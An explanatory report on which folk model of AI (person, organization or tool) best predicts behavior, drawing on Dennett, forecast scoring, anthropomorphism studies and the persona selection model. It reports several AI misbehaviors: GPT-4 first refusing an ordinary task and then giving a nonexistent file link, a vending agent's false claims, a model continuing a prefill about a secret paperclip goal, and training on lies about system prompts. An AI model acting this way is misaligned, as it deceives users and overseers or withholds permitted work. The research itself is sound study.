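# Person, organization or tool: which everyday model of AI best predicts what it does

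## What it means for a model of AI to predict well

A folk model of artificial intelligence (AI) is an everyday idea of what kind of thing an AI system is, which people use to guess what it will do. This report compares three. The person model treats the system as an individual mind with beliefs, aims and a character. The organization model treats it as a company or bureaucracy, made of parts that may not share one aim. The tool model treats it as an artifact that performs a function for its user. "Folk" means the same here as in "folk psychology". *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) explains that folk beliefs come from ordinary dealings with a thing. They need not rest on controlled experiments.

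Suppose a company has an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, run a small vending business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and answers customers. Someone using the person model pictures a shopkeeper who wants to make money and remembers yesterday's promises. They expect the agent to keep its word, and to be harder to fool after a customer has talked it into a bad discount. Someone using the organization model wants to know which component does what. If one component writes to customers and another sets prices, the first may well promise a price that the second doesn't set, without any deception. Someone using the tool model expects the agent to order stock when supplies run low and to follow the owner's pricing rule, and attributes a wrong result to a bad instruction or a fault.

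A folk model of AI predicts well only if it gives its user reason to expect something beforehand, since explanations are easy to find after the event. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a real agent with this job, a version of the AI company Anthropic's Claude, that promised to deliver goods to a customer "in person", wearing a red tie and a navy blazer. None of the three models gives much reason to expect this. Shopkeepers know whether they have a body, bureaucracies make absurd mistakes but seldom of this kind, and vending software doesn't normally claim to wear clothes. Yet each model can explain the episode afterwards, as the work of a confused clerk, a form letter from the wrong department or a malfunction. The paper's own explanation also comes after the event. On its theory, the assistant is a character that the underlying text predictor learned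 to simulate, and the predictor learned from text that is mostly about humans.

The person model is a form of anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines as attributing human-like properties, including mental states, emotions, intentions and agency, to non-human entities. The definition applies whether or not the system's workings or behavior warrant the attribution, so calling a prediction anthropomorphic does not show that it is wrong. The paper uses a separate term, the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, for when users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify. Both differ from anthropomorphic design, in which the maker gives a system human-like features such as a name, a voice or the word "I".

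### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained what it means to predict something's behavior by treating it as a mind. His example was a person playing against a chess computer and trying to guess its next move.

Using the physical stance, the player would predict the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

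From the design stance, the player assumes that each part does its job and predicts what will happen by following the program. We make most predictions about machines this way. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They can't predict what the clock will do if somebody fills it with liquid helium, because nobody designed it for that.

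The best chess programs were already too complex in 1971 for their own designers to follow in this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player treats the machine as a rational agent. The player works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts the move that best serves those wants given those beliefs. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, people expect it to go to the cheese.

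Each step up takes less work but adds a way to be wrong. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks. An intentional prediction fails then too, and also wherever the design falls short of the best one. It also depends on the observer's skill, because a weak player cannot work out the machine's best move. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) describes the same situation in the match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. Facts about the program's code were no use to Lee, so he could only ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do. One of AlphaGo's moves still surprised him because it looked irrational to him.

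The intentional stance is also coarse. Someone using it may predict with some confidence which side a politician will take in a speech, but not the exact words. In chess, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with any merit.

Dennett thought that whether a chess computer really has beliefs makes no difference to predicting its moves. A player who speaks of the machine's "beliefs" and one who speaks of its "information-store" do the same calculation and arrive at the same move. A player chooses a stance for practical reasons and needs no view on whether the machine is conscious.

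Some stances are better than others. Astrology is a popular strategy for predicting people, and it doesn't work. Treating a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay at the center of the civilized world predicts its behavior perfectly, but adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay put. Whether a stance succeeds is, in Dennett's phrase, "perfectly objective". In 1981 he went further and argued that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, though he said he had persuaded few people of this. Comparing folk models requires only the weaker claim that one can judge a stance by its predictions.

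The tool model is an everyday version of the design stance. The person model starts from the intentional stance and usually adds human traits. Dennett imagined predicting creatures on a distant planet by assuming only that they perceive, reason and act. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it gives them no human foibles or pleasures. People who picture the vending agent as a shopkeeper tend to give it foibles, such as pride in the shop or boredom on a slow day. Whether the agent has these traits is a separate question from whether it acts rationally. The organization model applies the design stance to the division of labor and, often, the intentional stance to each office.

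One can put the choice between stances in terms of probability. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a "device" directly by which output follows which input, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then weighs the two descriptions on behavior alone:

P(agent | behavior) / P(device | behavior) = [P(behavior | agent) / P(behavior | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

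The last term is what the observer believed before seeing the behavior. The middle term shifts that belief toward whichever description made the behavior more probable. Orseau and colleagues illustrated the method with an object moving about a toy grid, which is very different from a vending business. They also did not include an organization among the descriptions they compared.

For present-day language models there is a more direct test of the intentional stance. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number, read as a degree of belief, could predict what a model would answer. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they put 16 different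 prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They supposed that behind all 16 answers lay a single belief z between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" to prompt j rises with it:

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z), α sets how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and β sets how sharply its answer depends on the belief. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others on held-out cases. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

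This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to strong AI models helps predict what they do, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. It does not show that the person model predicts better than the tool model or the organization model, because Smolin and Wilder did not test either of those. They also warn against assuming that AI models form beliefs or respond to evidence as humans do. The beliefs are also less settled than a person's might be. When two of the AI models reasoned about the same case several times, roughly half of the variation in their later probability estimates was associated with which reasoning had come before. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which takes Dennett's pragmatic view of belief, likewise warns that changing the context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and that such models readily treat the description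 of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

### What the observer is predicting

Using the design stance requires some knowledge of a system's design, and today's AI assistants have an unusual one. They are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. Each network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between units are called "weights". In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

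Nobody writes rules for grammar or arithmetic into the network. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the network must have learned to multiply. Continuing a story requires some model of what the characters want. This stage produces a base model, which will continue any text and has no particular tendency to help anyone.

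Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. They may train it further on chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, as judged by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer.

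Developers then build the model into a system by adding a chat window, filters and access to the web. To make an agent, they add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model keep notes, use a browser or a computer, and keep planning and acting until the task is done. An AI organization is made up of several agents with different roles that communicate and work toward one goal.

If we think of an AI as a tool, we naturally ask what it was built to do, but that question has more than one answer. Developers trained the vending agent to predict text, then to give replies that they or their checks would approve, and the owner set it to sell snacks. These goals often lead to the same behavior, but they didn't when the agent mentioned a blazer, which a human shopkeeper in a text might plausibly do but which doesn't help sell snacks. It also matters whether the forecast is about the model or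 the whole agent, because a better browser may let an agent succeed where it used to fail without any change to the model's weights.

### Five questions

"What will the AI do?" is too loose a question to score. A folk model may have to answer any of these:

- What can the system do? The vending agent may or may not be able to reconcile a month of invoices.
- What will it choose, among the things it can do? A customer pleads for a refund that the owner's rules forbid.
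- How will training change it? If developers reward the agent for sales, it might become pushier with customers only, or less honest in its reports to the owner too.
- How will several systems act together? Three agents that share the shop may catch each other's mistakes or pass them along.
- How much harm should anyone expect? This depends on all the other answers, and also on what the agent has access to and who is watching.

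There is no reason to expect one folk model to predict best on all five questions. Someone who thinks of the agent as a shopkeeper might be right about the refund and badly wrong about the invoices, because a task that is easy for a person may be hard for an LLM. A result on one question is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters met the grading problem long before AI researchers did. They had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem at the US Weather Bureau. His score, in the form now usual for yes-or-no events, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

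Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a confident forecast adds little to the score when it is right but a lot when it is wrong. Suppose one observer gives the vending agent a 90% chance of getting an order right and another gives it 60%. If the agent fails, the confident observer scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the cautious one scores 0.6² = 0.36. If it succeeds, they score 0.01 and 0.16.

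The score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is p, a forecast of f has an average score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its orders right. An observer who always says 90% averages 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Always saying 60% averages 0.22, and always saying 70% averages 0.21. To do better than 0.21, an observer has to predict *which* orders will go wrong, and a folk model has to help with this to be useful. An observer who used the person model to get down to 0.14 would have removed a third of the error left to someone who knew only the success rate. Taking the intentional stance toward Dennett's lectern fails the same test because it doesn't improve predictions of what the lectern will do.

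Scoring forecasts based on folk models raises two further difficulties. First, people have to supply the probabilities, and two people who both think of the agent as a shopkeeper may give quite different numbers, so the score measures an observer using a model and only indirectly the model itself. Second, the score barely separates forecasts of rare events, which matter most for the question about harm. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% receives 0.000001, a tiny difference even though one observer thought the disaster ten times as likely as the other. Telling the two observers apart would take a very large number of cases, including disasters that people would want to prevent.

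### Trust, liking and beliefs about consciousness

Much research on how people see AI measures something other than forecasts. Trust is the measure most easily mistaken for a forecast. Two users may both rate their trust in the vending agent at eight out of ten, one meaning that it will get the invoices right and the other that it will not pass on their card details. No outcome would prove either rating wrong. A trust rating becomes testable once the user says what the agent will succeed at and how often. Accurate prediction doesn't require trust either, and the owner who trusts the agent least may predict it best because they have seen exactly where it fails.

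Liking the agent is even less related to predicting what it does. A developer can give it a warm voice and a first name without changing how it orders stock, so customers who like it more for those features have learned nothing about its orders. According to Freire and colleagues, the ELIZA effect shows that people's readiness to see a mind can come from their own habits of interpretation, and more capable dialogue could strengthen this tendency.

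People can credit a system with planning and self-control without believing that it is conscious, and Dennett's chess example relies on the first kind of attribution. Datteri quotes two researchers on human-robot interaction, Thellman and Ziemke, who knew of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real affect their ability to predict it. Datteri takes this lack of evidence as a reason to test whether they do. He also doubts that people can attribute a mental state to something without some commitment to that state being real. A person who thinks the vending agent can suffer may expect it to avoid abusive customers. In that case, the expectation about customers is the prediction to record and score, and two people can share it while disagreeing about whether the agent feels anything.

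## Which models people hold, and what changes them

When Americans describe AI in their own words, they compare it to something man-made about twice as often as to a person, and hardly ever to an organization. The best evidence is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 12,933 US adults, about 1,000 a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" with their best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers blocked pasting, discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, and ended up with about 11,800 valid metaphors.

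They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and to put answers with similar numbers together. This gave 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors". They did not sort the 20 by folk model, but doing so gives roughly this:

| What people compared AI to | Dominant metaphors | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made thing | tool (10%), search engine (9%), computer (7%), library (5%), mirror (4%), synthesizer (3%) | 39% |
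| A person | assistant (8%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), thief (0.5%) | 17% |
| A brain or a robot | brain (10%), robot (8%) | 18% |
| Something else | future shaper (5%), genie (4%), animal, lifeform and unexplored realm (2% each), god and folklore character (1% each) | 16% |
| No dominant metaphor | | 10% |

The sorting is rough, since one answer in the library cluster compared AI to a librarian and one in the synthesizer cluster compared it to a painter. Asking people how AI works probably also draws more mechanical answers than asking what it will do next.

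None of the 20 metaphors is an organization. The closest is the assistant cluster, which includes employees, but an employee is one person in an organization. Some of the 1,160 answers that fit no cluster may have compared AI to a company or a government office. The smallest cluster, thief, had only 57 answers, so organization metaphors were probably rarer than that, or worded so differently that the software did not group them. On this evidence, the organization model is hardly a folk model, and most people would have to learn it from someone before they could use it.

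The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model estimated that "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in place of "AI". The teacher metaphor counts, for example, because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". More people compared AI to a teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot or god, and fewer to a computer, search engine, mirror or synthesizer. The tool metaphor showed no clear trend. The metaphors also became 41% warmer and 8% less suggestive of competence, even though developers were releasing stronger models at the time.

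The metaphor someone uses for AI predicts only a little about whether they trust it. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, age, gender, race, the date and how often the person used AI explained 12% of the variance in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the warmth, competence and human-likeness of each answer brought the total to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the first set of factors explained 10%, the metaphors added 2%, and the total with all three steps was 18%. Warmth and competence mattered much more than human-likeness. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more, but a survey like this can't show whether the metaphor caused the trust.

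These answers are now more than two years old. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), well ahead of robots and science fiction (8%) and search engines (3%). This doesn't show which folk model people hold, since someone can think of a chatbot as a person or as a tool. Some people clearly treat it as a person. In a YouGov poll, one in five American adults under 30 said they had had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot, although 65% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI fly their plane without human oversight.

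People also mix the models. A respondent in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) called AI "just a tool" and, in the next sentence, "my companion". In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a group game with a teammate labeled as AI. They considered it trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but still saw its role as more like that of a tool than a teammate. So a survey that allows only one metaphor per person probably makes people's views look more consistent than they are.

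### Experiments that try to change the model

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's model of LLMs with a video of less than five minutes. They made three versions, each based on one of Dennett's stances. The machine video explained the mechanism that produces the text (the physical stance), the tool video explained which tasks LLMs are good for (the design stance), and the companion video presented LLMs as possible social partners with intentions of their own (the intentional stance). A fourth group watched no video. In November 2024, 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI rated from 1 to 7 how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

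People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated both cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) about half a point higher. Ratings for bodily capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were also drawing their own conclusions about capacities it hadn't mentioned.

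The machine and tool videos did not detectably change these ratings. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people mostly think of AI as a made thing to begin with, though those two videos may have been less persuasive on this point. But viewers of the tool video trusted LLM outputs more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), although they saw less of a mind in the system.

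It's harder to change what people do than what they believe. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and got the same effect on beliefs. This time the participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious LLM. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving is banned there. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The only difference was that viewers of the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Self-contradicting answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so the extra caution doesn't show that the machine video made anyone a better judge of Theta.

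Using Theta also changed some people's beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after the quiz gave scores 0.4 points lower than those who rated them before it. Among people who had watched the tool video, the difference was 0.5 points. A few minutes with an unreliable system lowered ratings about as much as the companion video raised them.

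Smaller changes in wording seem to have less effect. In a conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) varied whether a news story used human-like or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people ascribed to LLMs. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but not above adults. For experience, the capacity to feel, they rated it below all of these except robots. Stone's results may differ from those of Chen and colleagues because a metaphor in a news story is a much weaker message than a video arguing that LLMs are companions. This is a guess, since neither study varied the strength of the message.

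Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) also found little overall effect, this time on trust, in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They wrote short pitches for 16 imaginary products, each in a human-like and a plain version, and showed 954 people pairs of these descriptions. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the human-like description 51% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. Human-like wording helped recommender systems and personal assistants but hurt a legal adviser called Judy. Some people didn't realize that the plain descriptions were about AI. One participant, after reading about an email assistant that used "automatic pattern matching", said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI".

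Telling people about a system's *motives* has a larger effect. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each of 310 participants that a mental health chatbot cared about them, that it would try to manipulate them, or that it had no motives. The chatbot was the same whichever description they heard. According to Zewe's MIT News account of the study, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who heard the caring description believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral one and 44% for the manipulative one. People who thought the chatbot cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effects were stronger for the half of participants who talked to a system based on GPT-3 than for the half who talked to a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

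People who believed the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more positively, it replied more positively, and the gap between their conversations and other people's widened as they talked. This makes forecasts harder to score, because someone who expects a warm reply can bring one about. If a customer thinks the vending agent is friendly, writes to it kindly and gets a kind answer, the prediction was correct. But another customer who expected hostility and wrote accordingly might also have been correct. A fairer test would have both customers predict how the agent will treat somebody else.

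A chatbot's manner may shape how people see it more than any description does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly young adults, talk to chatbots with different personalities. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. Going from the least to the most warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points out of 7, while competence had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues' companion video had raised a similar rating by only about 0.5. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but people also watch a video only once, whereas a chatbot's manner is present in every reply.

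Kadambi and colleagues found a different pattern for trust. Going from the least to the most competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while going from the least to the most warmth raised it by only 0.6. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* that making a chatbot more human-like led people to anthropomorphize it more in every country sampled, but that the same design choice could raise trust in one country and lower it in another.

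### Whose advice people take

People can believe an AI system is intelligent without believing it has feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested which of these two beliefs is associated with taking the system's advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults each made 40 judgments about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each judgment, they saw an answer labeled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so the researchers knew exactly how good it was.

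Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. They gave it an average of 59 for traits of intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for traits of experience, such as happiness and fear. Participants who credited it with more intelligence were much more likely to switch to its answer when it differed from their own, while those who credited it with more experience were slightly less likely to. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The data were roughly 50 times more probable if there was no link between believing it might be conscious and taking its advice than if there was a positive one.

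People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported trusting it more in general, but they didn't follow its advice more often than others did. From a questionnaire alone, researchers would have concluded that seeing a conscious mind in an AI makes people rely on it.

The part of the person model associated with taking factual advice is therefore close to Dennett's intentional stance, without added human feelings. Colombatto and colleagues did not manipulate these beliefs, so something else, such as a general enthusiasm for technology, could explain both the ratings and the switching. They also suggest that emotional traits may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

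Beliefs about an AI's values can change behavior more directly. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces with an AI assistant. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about trust, religion and similar topics. They let the AI write an average of 20% less of the final text. Their belief about its values made them more careful, even though most of its suggestions were neutral toward the values in the chart.

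### Whether anyone predicted better

Nearly all of these experiments measured beliefs about AI, trust in it or reliance on it, not forecasts of what it would do. Where the tasks had right answers, participants showed little sign of being able to tell good help from bad. Colombatto and colleagues' participants took accurate and inaccurate advice about equally often, and finished with 63% of answers correct, the same as before they saw any advice. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, though the difference may be due to chance. But Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, and Colombatto and colleagues did not design their task to detect learning.

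*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether understanding an AI system better helps. The researchers showed each of 48 people one of two videos about an AI writing assistant. One video explained only how to use it, and the other also explained how it works. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which the researchers had rigged to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes.

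People who had learned how the assistant works understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues think these people may have trusted it too much because they felt they understood it. In a pilot with eight people, however, 11% of the suggestions that the better-informed group accepted contained errors, compared with 22% for the other group. With samples this small, the safest conclusion is that learning how a system works doesn't reliably help people catch its mistakes. Both videos treated the assistant as a tool, so the experiment didn't compare the tool model with the person model.

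No participants in these experiments were told that an AI system is like an organization, such as a company whose departments may disagree. Chen and colleagues compared a machine, a tool and a companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared a kind person, a manipulative person and a system with no motives. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would believe the organization model, or what they would then expect of AI.

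Researchers could test the three models directly by teaching each one to a different group of people. They would ask everyone for the probability that the vending agent will take particular actions, such as refusing a refund or promising a price it doesn't charge, then run the agent and compare the groups' Brier scores. Dreyfuss and Raux did part of this when they presented an AI as a black box and had people predict how well it would perform.

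## The case for treating AI as a person

The management professor Ethan Mollick made the practical case for the person model in *On the necessity of a sin* (2024), where the sin is anthropomorphism. He claims that people find AI easiest to work with if they think of it as an alien person rather than a machine built by humans. He doesn't think AI systems are conscious or have feelings, and he calls words like "thinks" metaphors.

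Mollick's main reason for treating AI as a person is that LLMs don't behave as people expect software to. The same input can produce different outputs, and even computer scientists can't fully explain why LLMs can do what they do. When Mollick was writing, LLMs were good at human tasks such as writing and coming up with ideas, and bad at machine tasks such as repeating a process exactly. Their faults also looked human. They made things up, were confident when wrong and were occasionally lazy. For example, GPT-4 first told Mollick that it couldn't make an animation that zooms in on a dog. After a pep talk it agreed to try, then gave him a link to a file that didn't exist. It made the animation after he told it more sternly to just do it.

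Someone who thinks of AI as a person might try encouraging it when it is reluctant, as a manager would with an employee, which nobody would try with a spreadsheet. Mollick thinks managers and teachers are often the best users of AI because they are used to working out where somebody else has gone wrong. He also thinks a more obvious personality could make AI safer, since people expect a computer to be right but know to check an intern's work.

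Mollick's advice is about getting good work out of AI, and he didn't score any forecasts. His animation story can't show that the encouragement mattered, because by his own account GPT-4 might have answered differently the second time anyway. The word "alien" is a bigger problem for prediction, because it covers every case in which AI doesn't act like a person but gives no way to predict when those cases will occur. A stronger argument for the person model would explain where the human-like behavior comes from, and therefore where to expect it to stop.

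### The character and the network

Marks and colleagues attempt that explanation with their persona selection model. They start from the point that an LLM can't continue a story well without some model of what the characters want. In one example, a base model completes a story about a man who secretly wants a job and gives a rival for it a lukewarm reference. Pre-training text contains a vast number of people, real and fictional, as well as robots and chatbots, and the LLM learns to write them all. Marks and colleagues call these characters "personas".

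Post-training then works on one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues set out the theory in four steps:

1. After pre-training, many different Assistants are possible. The LLM in effect gives some probability to a helpful one, a rude one, a manipulative one and so on.
2. Each post-training example is evidence about which Assistant is the right one. It raises the probability of characters who would give the trained reply and lowers the probability of the others.
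3. The result is still a range of characters, which the conversation narrows further. The Assistant need not be the same in every conversation.
4. To predict what the AI system will do, ask what the Assistant would do.

The case for treating AI as a person applies only to the Assistant. The LLM is more like an author, and Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real. People can't infer what Shakespeare wanted from Hamlet's desire for revenge. Similarly, the Assistant can have goals and beliefs whether or not the network that produces it is anything like a human.

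This distinction matters for prediction because the network can stop writing the character. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code. It had apparently treated the conversation as part of a program and continued it. Someone who pictured Claude simply as a person would have had no reason to expect this, but someone who pictured a text predictor writing a person might have expected trouble from a message that looks like code.

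The theory also accounts for human-like behavior that developers had no obvious reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". But the character isn't always an ordinary human. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught Claude this goal, and think the LLM learned it from fiction about AI. If they are right, anyone using the person model has to consider how AIs behave in fiction as well as how ordinary people behave.

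### What a false answer teaches

Developers often give an assistant hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may not want users to see them. They could train the assistant to answer questions about the prompt with "I do not have a system prompt", or to reply that it cannot disclose it. Both answers keep the prompt secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie will make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

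Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the LLM starts with a 10% probability that the Assistant is someone who lies when it is convenient. Such a character would falsely deny having a system prompt half the time, and an honest character 1% of the time. Training on one example of the false denial then raises the probability of a liar from 10% to (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 85%. If developers instead train the open refusal, which an honest character would give 90% of the time and a liar 45% of the time, the probability of a liar falls to about 5%. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this exactly, so the theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view is too strong.

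The prediction is useful because it covers more than the question used in training. If developers train the vending agent to deny having a system prompt, it should also become more likely to tell customers that a snack is sold out when it isn't. The tool model gives little reason to expect that changing one canned answer would affect others. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on each reply, and comparing how often they lie about unrelated things. Marks and colleagues argue for the prediction but report no such experiment. It does fit with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad bad behavior.

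They apply the same reasoning to emotions. If developers train a warm, friendly assistant to deny having any feelings, the LLM may infer that the Assistant is hiding its feelings, as people probably would about a person who acted that way.

### Evidence from inside the network

While an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what patterns in these numbers represent. If post-training selects and refines a character that already exists, patterns that represent its traits should be present before post-training starts.

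Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-3, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They had the model write about an evil character and about a harmless one, averaged the activations in each case, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

A "persona vector" is a direction in the space of a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Adding a multiple of the vector for evil to the activations while the model writes should make the text more evil. Researchers call this steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made vectors for four traits: evil, flattery, rudeness and humor. The first working vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pre-training, though humor barely emerged by the end of it. Vectors from the base model also steered the finished assistant,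 so post-training had not built these traits from nothing.

Steering changes a model's tendencies but doesn't give it a wholly evil character. In one test, it raised the average rating for evil from about 2 to about 14 out of 100. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who studied only traits, also warn that researchers use "persona" loosely for traits, roles and characters. A model can have a direction for rudeness without containing a whole rude person.

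In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' normal Assistant. Evaluators and consultants were among the most similar, and bards and ghosts among the least. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the normal Assistant. When they steered the model Qwen away from the Assistant, told it to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a language model.

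Steering base models toward the Assistant end of the axis made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant. This suggests that the Assistant is built from helpful human characters, as the theory predicts, and that the idea of being an AI comes later.

But the models didn't always stay in character. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, they remained close to the Assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI itself, they drifted away from it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis. The further a reply was from the Assistant end, the more harmful the answer to the next question tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Human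 behavior depends on the conversation too, but a philosophical question doesn't usually change who people think they are. Predicting an AI with the person model therefore requires knowing what kind of conversation the AI is in.

Two other results fit the idea that post-training draws on what is already there. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content from a base model's activations as well as from a post-trained model's. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to give a model's persona certain values from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. The researchers infer that pre-training had instilled the values and that post-training turned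 them into behavior.

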